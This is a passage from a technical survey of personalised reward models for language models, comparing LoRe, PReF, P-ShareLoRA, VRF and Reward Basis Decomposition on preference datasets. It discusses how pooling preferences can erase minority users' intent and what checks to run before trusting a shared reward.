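A single reward fitted to equal numbers of choices from all three would predict 50% for everyone, which is right only for Noor.

Now Priya joins and makes four choices between pairs like this one. If she picks the instructions three times, the best-fitting weights are about (0.77, 0.23). If she picks them all four times, the weights reach their limit of (1, 0), which predicts that she will prefer instructions 88% of the time. Without the constraint, the weights would grow without limit when all her choices agree. But a single choice of the instructions would also put Priya at (1, 0), because LoRe shares the components across users but doesn't shrink a new user's weights towards the group's.

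Non-negative weights also exclude some users, as they would have excluded Cora. With these two components, LoRe cannot represent someone who likes detail and dislikes warmth. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, using 60 artificial users, some of whom liked what others disliked. With one component, LoRe predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, about the same as guessing, because every user's only weight must be 1. A method with signed weights predicted 89.0% with one component. With two components, LoRe predicted 88.8%, since one component can be the reverse of the other.

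In general, non-negative weights therefore require at most one extra component. Three components with non-negative weights can replace two with signed weights, because a triangle with its corners far enough apart can enclose any set of points on a plane.

### LoRe's published results and a bug

The LoRe paper, dated April 2025, reports tests on three datasets:

- *PersonalLLM* has artificial users. Ten existing reward models score eight responses to each prompt, and each user is a random mixture of the ten. The paper used 1,000 users for training and 1,000 new ones, who supplied nine choices each.
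- *TL;DR* contains paid workers' choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. The paper used 20 workers for training and 20 new ones, with 50 choices each.
- *PRISM* records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses in their own conversations with 21 language models. The paper used 643 people for training and 643 new ones, with about four choices each.

The baselines were a single Bradley–Terry reward for everyone, VPL, and PAL, which scores a response by its distance from a user's ideal point. LoRe was the most accurate on all three datasets. Its largest gain was on PRISM, where it predicted 71.0% of new users' held-out choices, compared with 61.0% for the single reward, 59.0% for PAL and 58.2% for VPL.

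These figures are probably unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's public code and could not reach the published accuracies. They found that the code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a Python list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected text given to the embedding model. A reward could then identify the preferred response by its formatting alone. When they formatted both responses identically, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the accuracy of the pretrained reward model without any fitting. They add that, according to private correspondence with LoRe's developers, the bug affected the published numbers.

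How it did so is less clear. The faulty code gives about 98%, not the 71.0% published for PRISM. A single shared reward should also be able to detect the formatting, yet the published single reward reached only 61.0% on PRISM. The bug is documented in detail, but the evidence linking it to the published figures comes from the correspondence.

The replication also tested LoRe on Community Alignment, a dataset not used in the original paper, with 200 people who made a median of 225 choices each. With five or more components, LoRe predicted over 99% of its training choices but only about 61% of held-out ones, 3 points below the pretrained reward model. The shared part can overfit even though LoRe keeps the personal part small. Each component adds 4,096 numbers to A, so a model with eight components fits about 33,000 numbers to roughly 27,000 training choices. A fit with penalties on the size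 of the rewards predicted 67% of held-out choices.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) provide a second check in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, where they reran LoRe as a baseline on the same three datasets. They used a smaller language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and trained all of it instead of freezing the embeddings. The table gives accuracy on new users, in per cent.

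| Dataset | Single reward, LoRe paper | LoRe, LoRe paper | Single reward, rerun | LoRe, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| TL;DR, 150 choices per training user | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| PRISM | 61.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 |

In the rerun, LoRe trails the single reward on two datasets, and its lead on TL;DR is within the variation between runs. The rerun isn't an exact replication, and Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Still, two groups independently found that LoRe's advantage on PRISM disappeared.

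### PReF and the choice of questions

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, published a similar method a month before LoRe. Their method, PReF, writes a user's reward as

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y)

where φ is a set of *base reward functions* computed by a small language model, and λᵢ is the user's weight vector. The weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. A penalty on the sum of their squares keeps them small, which pulls a user with few choices towards indifference and not towards the average user.

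As with ELIRL, the result depends on the starting point. PReF therefore puts the training choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and starts from the table's best low-rank approximation, found by singular value decomposition. This works only if many people have judged the same pairs, but PRISM's participants mostly judged different ones. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models imitate participants and supply 50 judgements per prompt, so their PRISM results are mainly about simulated people.

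PReF's main advantage is that it chooses what to ask a new user. It keeps a matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p) φφᵀ + βI

where the sum runs over the questions so far, φ is now the difference between the two responses' base rewards, p is the predicted probability of the user's choice, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A close call, with p near 50%, adds more to H than a predictable one. The uncertainty about a new pair is √(φᵀH⁻¹φ). Suppose earlier questions have raised H to 5 for detail, while it is still 1 for warmth. A pair that differs by 1 in detail then has an uncertainty of 0.45, and a pair that differs by 1 in warmth has an uncertainty of 1, so PReF asks about warmth. It generates two new responses that differ as nearly as possible in the most uncertain direction. In the experiments, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

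One test used Attributes, a dataset of 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as a preference for concise answers. PReF estimated a new user's weights and used them to pick a response. A language model acting as the user then compared that response with the original model's. The table shows how often the personalised response won.

| Method | 5 choices | 10 choices | 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
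| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL matches PReF with five choices but stops improving after ten. Training a separate reward model for each user required about 25 times as much data as PReF to reach the same accuracy. In tests on PRISM, PReF won 76.7% of comparisons after five choices, while responses that followed instructions participants had written for themselves won 61.9%.

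Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using base reward functions learned from the simulated users. Each volunteer made 15 choices, which PReF used to estimate their weights on these functions, and then 15 more between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised version. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is evidence from real people, but it does not isolate the effect of personalisation, because the study did not include a version tuned to the average volunteer, which might also have beaten the default.

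In Lee and colleagues' rerun on PersonalLLM's most varied users, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new users, well below the 90.5% of a single reward. The benchmark supplies fixed pairs, so PReF could not use its main strength, choosing which questions to ask.

### Shared low-rank adaptation

LoRe and PReF personalise a handful of weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, personalise part of the reward model itself. They use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), the kind of two-matrix correction that FLoRA adds to a robot's frozen reward model. In their method, P-ShareLoRA, a layer's weights for user i are

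Θᵢ = Θ₀ + B Wᵢ

where Θ₀ holds the original weights, B is a thin matrix that all users share, and Wᵢ is a thin matrix of the user's own. B determines the directions in which the model can change, and Wᵢ determines how far it moves along each one for that user. Unlike LoRe's fixed embeddings, this lets users differ in how the model reads a response as well as in how it scores one.

This flexibility requires many more personal parameters. For a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a correction of rank 16, each Wᵢ has 65,536 entries. A fully separate correction would have 131,072 entries per user, so sharing B saves at most half.

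Liu and colleagues prove that sharing k directions across users reduces the number of choices needed from each user, but introduces an error that more data cannot remove. This error depends on how much of the variation between users lies outside the shared directions, and it is zero if they capture all of that variation. The bound for an individual also includes the gap between that person's true parameters and the best shared approximation, so it is looser for an unusual user.

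The experiment used the five TL;DR workers who had made the most choices, with 5,373 training choices each. On Llama-3 8B, P-ShareLoRA predicted 74.65% of held-out choices, against 73.25% for the best earlier method. On the older GPT-J 6B, it predicted 66.93%, against 66.13%. The baselines were one correction for all workers, a separate correction for each worker, and a method that shares the first 70% of the layers and personalises the rest. Liu and colleagues tried three training procedures, and a different one did best on each model, so part of the small lead may come from picking the best of three.

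All five workers were in the training data, so the experiment does not measure how many choices a new user would have to make. That number is likely much larger than for LoRe or PReF because each user has so many personal parameters.

### Variational reward factorisation

Priya's example showed that one choice can put a new user at an extreme. Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorisation (VRF) addresses this problem by representing each user as a distribution in a shared *preference space* instead of a single point. Each reward component also has a distribution in that space, and the user's weight on a component depends on how close the two distributions are.

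For a new user, VRF works in three steps:

1. A neural network reads each choice separately and turns it into a normal distribution with a mean and a variance.
2. VRF multiplies these distributions together. The combined mean gives more weight to choices with a small variance, and the combined variance shrinks as choices accumulate. Ten choices with a variance of 1 each give a combined variance of 0.1.
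3. VRF measures the distance from the user's distribution to each component's distribution, counting differences in both mean and spread, and converts the distances into non-negative weights that add up to 1. Closer components get more weight.

The network learned from many users how to interpret a choice, so a new user benefits from what it learned after making only one choice. VRF also needs no optimisation for a new user. Estimating the weights took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for LoRe, PReF and PAL.

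Uncertainty plays a smaller role in VRF than the name suggests. The combined variance does not depend on whether a user's choices agree, so it can be the same for two choices that point in opposite directions as for two that point the same way. If all the components have the same spread, the user's uncertainty adds the same amount to every distance and has no effect on the weights.

VRF also changes the Bradley–Terry formula to make predictions more cautious when the components disagree. It divides the reward difference by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the components' reward differences under the user's weights. For Maya's choice about the tap, the components' differences are 2 and −2, the weighted difference is 1.2 and v is 2.56. The adjustment lowers the predicted probability that she prefers the instructions from 77% to 70%. Because v measures only how much the components disagree,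 the probability would drop even if Maya's weights were known exactly.

This adjustment seems to matter most on real data. VRF's overall accuracy on PRISM was 61.8% with it, but 58.2% when Lee and colleagues trained VRF with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which was below the 60.1% of a single reward. VRF also reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies on PRISM from the single reward's 8.4 percentage points to 2.7, although the gap rose slightly on TL;DR with 150 choices per training user.

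### How the four methods compare

| Method | Shared by all users | Personal | Choices from each new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Components computed from frozen embeddings | Non-negative weights that add up to 1 | About 4 (PRISM), 9 (PersonalLLM), 50 (TL;DR) |
| PReF | Base reward functions computed by a small language model | Weights of either sign | 5 to 20, with questions chosen by the method |
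| P-ShareLoRA | One thin matrix per adapted layer | A second thin matrix per adapted layer | Not tested in the main experiment, which used 5,373 from each existing user |
| VRF | Reward components, their distributions and the network that reads choices | A distribution in preference space, which determines the weights | 9 (PersonalLLM), about 10 (PRISM), 50 (TL;DR) |

The gains are largest for simulated users, whom researchers built from a few shared components. On PersonalLLM's most varied users, VRF predicted 95.1% of new users' choices, compared with 90.5% for a single reward. The single reward also does well there because each pair consists of the user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of eight, so few pairs are close in score.

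With real people the margins are much smaller. VRF reached 62.4% on new TL;DR workers, against 60.4% for the single reward, and 61.6% on new PRISM users, against 60.2%. Each new PRISM user had about nine held-out choices, so VRF predicted about one more choice correctly for every eight people.

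## When pooling erases individual intent

A personal reward gives only one extra correct prediction for every eight people. This may be because people want much the same things from a chatbot, or because sharing removed their differences before anyone could measure them. Sharing can remove differences in four ways, each with its own remedy. All four can happen even when a method learns from everybody at once, so they are separate from the forgetting that later tasks can cause.

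### A preference outside the basis

Suppose a fourth driver, Dina, dislikes both closeness and speed. Her weights are (−2, −1, 0), and the shared components are still (−2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Assume that ELIRL's single-task estimate of her weights is exact. With the same settings as in Ana's worked update, ELIRL then minimises

0.2(|s₁| + |s₂|) + (−2 + 2s₁)² + (−1 − s₁)² + s₂²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 10s₁ = 5.8, so the coefficients are 0.58 and 0, and the rebuilt weights are (−1.16, 0.58, 0). The weight on speed is now positive, although Dina dislikes speed. Given a choice between speeds of 2 and 4 on an empty road, she picks the slower one 88% of the time, but the rebuilt reward predicts that she picks the faster one 76% of the time. Removing the penalty would not fix this, since the weights would then be (−1.2, 0.6, 0). More recordings would not help either, because the estimate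 was already exact.

As with a missing reward feature, this error may not show up in the recordings. Following is worth −2 to Dina, tailgating −5 and overtaking −6. The weights (−6, 3, −2), which the basis can express, give them values of 6, 3 and 2. The differences between the manoeuvres are the same, so these weights predict her choices among the three perfectly. But they also imply that she loves speed and avoids the left lane, and they make the faster option almost certain on the empty road. If the researcher had recorded only these three manoeuvres and used the real H in place of the identity matrix, ELIRL would move towards these weights.

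Adding Dina to the training data would change the basis little. She is one driver in a hundred, so she contributes 1% of the objective, and with a fixed number of components, one that suited her would displace one that others use. A better remedy is to give each driver a penalised personal addition that may point outside the basis:

θᵢ = L wᵢ + δᵢ

The part of Dina's weights that the basis cannot represent is (−0.8, −1.6, 0). If the penalty shrinks this part by half, her estimate becomes (−1.6, −0.2, 0), and her weight on speed has the right sign again.

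### A prior that is too narrow

Under a hierarchical prior, the estimate for an unusual person can need many observations to move away from the group mean. In the earlier one-weight example, the group mean is 1, the variance between people is 0.25 and the noise variance is 1. A driver whose true weight on speed is −1 supplies observations that average −1. The table applies the shrinkage formula and gives the expected squared error for this driver.

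| Observations | Weight on the driver's own data | Estimate | Error with the prior | Error of a separate fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The driver appears to like speed after one observation and indifferent to it after four. The same prior halves the group's average error at four observations but makes this driver's error about four times larger.

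The driver is four standard deviations from the mean, and a normal distribution would produce such a driver only about once in 30,000. If one driver in a hundred has a weight near −1, the prior is wrong, but learning it from the group barely corrects it because the estimated variance rises only from 0.25 to 0.29. After eight observations averaging −1, the learned prior gives an estimate of −0.40. A prior with two types of driver, 99% centred on 1 and 1% centred on −1, gives −0.78 from the same data. This improvement depends on knowing that the second type exists, which requires data from enough drivers to notice it.

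### Components that can only add

The non-negative weights in *LoRe* cannot express opposite tastes on a single component. Suppose the only component is warmth, which scores a warm reply 1 point above a plain one. One user's true weight is 2, so they choose the warm reply 88% of the time. Another user's is −2, so they choose it 12% of the time. If weights could be any non-negative number, the best fit would be 2 for the first user and 0 for the second, which would make the second user look indifferent. LoRe's weights must also add up to 1, so both users get a weight of 1 and share one reward. The best shared reward scores the two replies equally and predicts that each user picks the warm reply 50% of the time.

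One extra component is enough to remove this limit, so the limit matters most when a developer uses very few components to reduce the data needed, or when the fitted components all capture other preferences.

### One reward for a divided group

A single shared reward has no separate weights for each person. Suppose 70% of users choose response A over response B 88% of the time, and the other 30% choose A only 12% of the time. Together, they choose A 65% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives A a reward 0.63 higher than B. A language model trained to maximise that reward gives everyone A, including the 30% who prefer B.

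The pooled prediction is 23 points too low for the majority and 53 points too high for the minority. With a 90/10 split, the errors are 8 and 69 points. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves in general that the minority's error grows with the majority's share. The paper also notes that assuming a single preference may be reasonable for qualities people agree on, such as factuality and safety.

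Pooling can misrepresent more users as the number of traits they disagree on grows. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, describes a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at once. If each trait split users 70/30 independently, only 34% would be in the majority on all three, so a single reward that followed the majority on each trait would be wrong on at least one for the other 66%.

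### Hidden context and the voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the identity of the person choosing, the instructions they followed, the day of the week and their own inconsistency.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. With two responses, the majority's choice wins, but with more it can lose. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Response B beats A 40% of the time and C always, for an average of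 70%. The pooled reward therefore ranks B first, even though most people prefer A. If the 60% falsely claimed to like C more than B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. They warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport in this way.

Borda count also doesn't account for the strength of people's preferences. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If the information is worth −1 point to 80% of users and 10 points to the other 20%, it is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the choices go against it.

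Collecting more anonymous comparisons does not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons with hidden context. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly shows that, for populations with several types of user, this ranking cannot be learned without information about the annotators. Most remedies therefore require recording who made each choice.

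When nobody recorded it, a developer can still look for signs of hidden context. Distributional preference learning fits a distribution of rewards to each response instead of a single number. A response that some people love and others hate gets a wide distribution. The share of variation that the visible features explain is

r² = variance of the average rewards / (variance of the average rewards + average variance within responses)

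Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together, so the method detected the mixture without labels for which criterion applied. But r² has no natural threshold, and a low value can mean either that people disagree with each other or that each person is inconsistent.

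They also used the distributions to choose more cautiously, ranking responses by a very low estimate of their reward. The reward model trained on both kinds of data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. A cautious version of one distributional model did so for 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the first model. This approach suits conflicts in which one side should have a veto. In a conflict of taste, it steers the chatbot away from anything that someone strongly dislikes, which may leave no one with what they want.

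### What happens to minority users

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared methods of personalising reward models on three datasets. They first measured how much users' preferences differed by counting the response pairs on which any users disagreed and checking how often each user agreed with the majority vote.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Agreement with the majority vote |
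|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (simulated users with opposite tastes) | 6 | 100% | 51% to 59% |
| TL;DR (paid workers) | 5 | 49% | 81% to 87% |
| PersonalLLM (existing reward models as users) | 8 | 87% | 33% to 93% |

Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets with real people, one method did worse and the others did about equally well.

One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A single reward for all users failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate model trained only on this user's data preserved them. Learning a shared reward and a personal vector together gave the best average accuracy, beating separate models by up to 6%, but the sharing that raised the average also hurt this user, whose preferences were only partly preserved. This evidence comes from one user, and separate models need far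 more data per person than most real users supply.

Modelling people separately also has drawbacks. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on individual preferences, its scores on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. There was little change on TL;DR, where there was little to personalise. Pooling had apparently preserved some qualities that nearly everyone would want.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a small simulation with three groups of 20 artificial raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model predicted 56.2% of choices in the best-served group and 41.2% and 40.3% in the other two. Clustering the choices and training one model per cluster raised these figures to 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1%. However, the pooled model was a poor baseline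 because it predicted only 46.9% of choices overall, which is worse than guessing. The groups were also equal in size, so the simulation does not show how being smaller than the others would affect a group.

The earlier *MaxMin-RLHF* trains a language model to serve whichever group currently gets the lowest reward. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) shows that this works less well as the minority shrinks, because there are fewer choices from which to estimate the minority's reward. It instead learns traits that the groups have in common and uses them to estimate each group's reward. Sharing can therefore help a small group if the group keeps its own reward. *MiCRo* (2025) also models several subpopulations, each with its own reward, and lets their proportions depend on the prompt.

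### Testing for individual preferences with Reward Basis Decomposition

None of these studies establishes how much real people's preferences differ once a good shared reward is in place. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to measure that. It combines a shared basis with a group mean and individual deviations:

rᵢ(x, y) = (w̄ + δᵢ) · A e(x, y)

As in LoRe, e(x, y) is the frozen embedding and A computes the shared components. The weights w̄ apply to the whole population, and δᵢ is user i's deviation from them. Both can be negative, so a user can dislike what the population likes. Setting every δᵢ to zero leaves only the population's reward, and the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the deviations contribute.

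The fit maximises the likelihood of all the choices, so people with more choices have more influence, and adds the penalty

λ_pop ‖Aᵀw̄‖² + λ_δ (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Aᵀδᵢ‖²

where N is the number of users. The penalty applies to the rewards themselves and not to the weights, whose values depend on the choice of basis. The second term shrinks each person towards the group, much as a hierarchical prior would, except that the researchers choose its strength by testing on held-out data.

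**Planted preferences.** To check that RBD could find individual preferences, Eldagla and colleagues used the 60 artificial users from their comparison with LoRe. Each user liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and all of them judged the same 1,200 responses. If each user had judged responses written for them, a single reward could have predicted their choices just from whose responses they were.

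On one split of the data, a single reward fitted to everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, and a reward fitted to the individual user predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. However, RBD matched only about half of the users to their own planted direction, so it predicts users' choices better than it identifies their tastes.

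They then added an artificial preference to PRISM's real data. They removed any existing preference along one direction of the embeddings and added a signal that half the users liked and half disliked, with 15 choices per user. Accuracy rose from 54% without a signal to 83% with one. Personal rewards predicted 88% of choices, while a single reward predicted 57%. PRISM's small number of choices per user is therefore enough to recover a strong preference of this kind.

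On real data from Community Alignment, RBD was 3 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model it started from, but all of the gain came from the shared part. Removing every personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, which is within the variation between runs. Weakening or removing the penalty on the personal parts made no difference, nor did restricting the test to the 141 people with at least 200 choices.

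The personal deviations did not help new users either. Eldagla and colleagues froze everything learned from 140 people and fitted only a deviation for each of 60 others.

| Choices from each new user | Shared reward alone | With a personal part | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

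On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices about as well as a reward fitted to somebody else did.

The shared reward was much more stable. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people from Community Alignment into two halves and fitted a shared reward to each. The reward from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own reward, with a difference of 0.2 points. Here too, rather different weights produced nearly the same behaviour, as the cosine between the two weight vectors was 0.37, where 1 would mean the same direction.

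The shared direction was hard to name. It seemed to favour confident, helpful and fluent answers, but the researchers had defined each concept using examples written by a language model. When a different model wrote the examples, the direction for one concept, repetition, was partly reversed.

### Two explanations for the missing effect

People may agree about most of the responses in these datasets. TL;DR supports this explanation, since its workers mostly agreed with the majority. Some apparent disagreement may also come from forcing people to choose, because two people with no preference between two responses will pick different ones half the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when data can separate this effect from lasting differences between people, which are the only differences a personal reward can predict.

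The other explanation is that individual preferences exist and these tests missed them. RBD avoids two of the four ways of erasing them, because its weights can be negative and each person has their own reward. The tests without a penalty also make a narrow prior an unlikely cause. A missing direction is harder to rule out, because removing the personal parts and fitting new users both keep everyone within the learned basis, so neither test could detect a taste like Dina's. The embeddings may also leave out what distinguishes people, since they come from a reward model trained on pooled preferences.

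The planted signal in PRISM was strong. Even its weakest version was half as large as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings, and half the population shared each taste. A weaker preference, or one held by a few people, would be harder to find. Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover with these data and embeddings.

An average can also hide large gains for the few people who matter most here. On Community Alignment, the contribution of the personal parts varied by about 0.2 points between runs. If one person in fifty gained 10 points from a personal reward, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, which the experiment could not distinguish from no effect. So the results are good evidence that most people in these datasets gain little from a personal reward of this type, but weak evidence about rare people whose preferences conflict with everyone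 else's.

The range of countries in PRISM doesn't guarantee useful differences in preference. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that diversity matters only when it would change which response a system recommends. People from two countries may still choose the same answer to most questions.

Lee and colleagues reported a small gain from personal weights on PRISM, where users average only 5.7 conversations, but the gain depended on their adjusted loss. Because they did not freeze the embeddings, their method may pick up differences that RBD's embeddings do not capture. Giving each user someone else's weights would show whether the gain came from fitting weights to the individual.

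Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, ran that test on explanations of why a product or place suited a user. A language model wrote 64 explanations, and several methods, including LoRe and PReF, each picked one. They scored each pick by its overlap with the user's own text. Using another user's fitted parameters changed the score by at most 0.0008, while typical scores were between 0.15 and 0.27. They attribute this to the prompt, which already contained a profile of the user, so all 64 candidates were personalised before selection. A personal reward can therefore have little effect even when users really do differ, if another part of the system has already accounted for their differences.

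### Checks to run before trusting a shared reward

One can score each person's held-out choices with their own reward, the group's reward and a reward fitted to someone else, then compare the results.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Own reward beats both others | The personal part captures something real about the individual |
| All three do equally well | There is little individual structure, or the method cannot find it |
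| Own reward does worse than the group's | The personal part has fitted noise and needs a stronger penalty |
| Own and another person's reward both beat the group's | The personal parts have captured something that the group's reward should contain |

The held-out data should be whole conversations, or new roads for drivers, because a personal reward can otherwise do well by memorising the situations. With 15 held-out choices, chance alone moves a person's accuracy by about 13 points in either direction, so it is safer to identify unusual people from the training data, for example those who agree with the majority less than half the time, and then average the held-out results for that group.

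Asking some people the same question twice also shows how predictable their choices are. If they give the same answer 80% of the time, and the questions are about equally hard, they choose their usual answer about 89% of the time, so no reward can predict their choices much more accurately than that. If the group's reward already predicts almost that well, personalising it would improve predictions little.

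One check is to measure the residual, the share of the squared length of a person's weights that lies outside the basis. In the driving example, the residual is 64% for Dina's weights and 1% for Ana's noisy estimate. But a large residual is not always a warning, since the lookalike weights (0, −1, 2) have a residual of 16% even though they predict Ana's choices perfectly. The problem is worse with language models. In an embedding with 4,096 numbers, an eight-component basis contains on average only 0.2% of the squared length of pure noise, so nearly all of anyone's estimation error falls outside it.

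The better test is to add the residual to the person's reward and see whether it improves predictions on held-out data. FLAIR applies a similar test to behaviour before it keeps a new strategy. The data must also vary enough to expose the error. The three manoeuvres differ in only two directions, so the two-component basis can reproduce any driver's choices among them, including Dina's.

**Planting a known preference** means changing some people's choices in the real data to follow a preference of known strength, then measuring how often the method recovers it. The test should use the real number of choices per person and several strengths, including weak ones. It should also vary how many people hold the preference, because a taste held by 1% of users may not help shape the basis as one shared by half of them does. Planting the preference only in new users, after the basis is fixed, tests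 whether the method can represent people who were not in the original data. For the drivers, this would mean adding artificial drivers who dislike speed, each with as many recordings as a real driver, and checking whether the fitted rewards predict that they choose the slower speed on an empty road.
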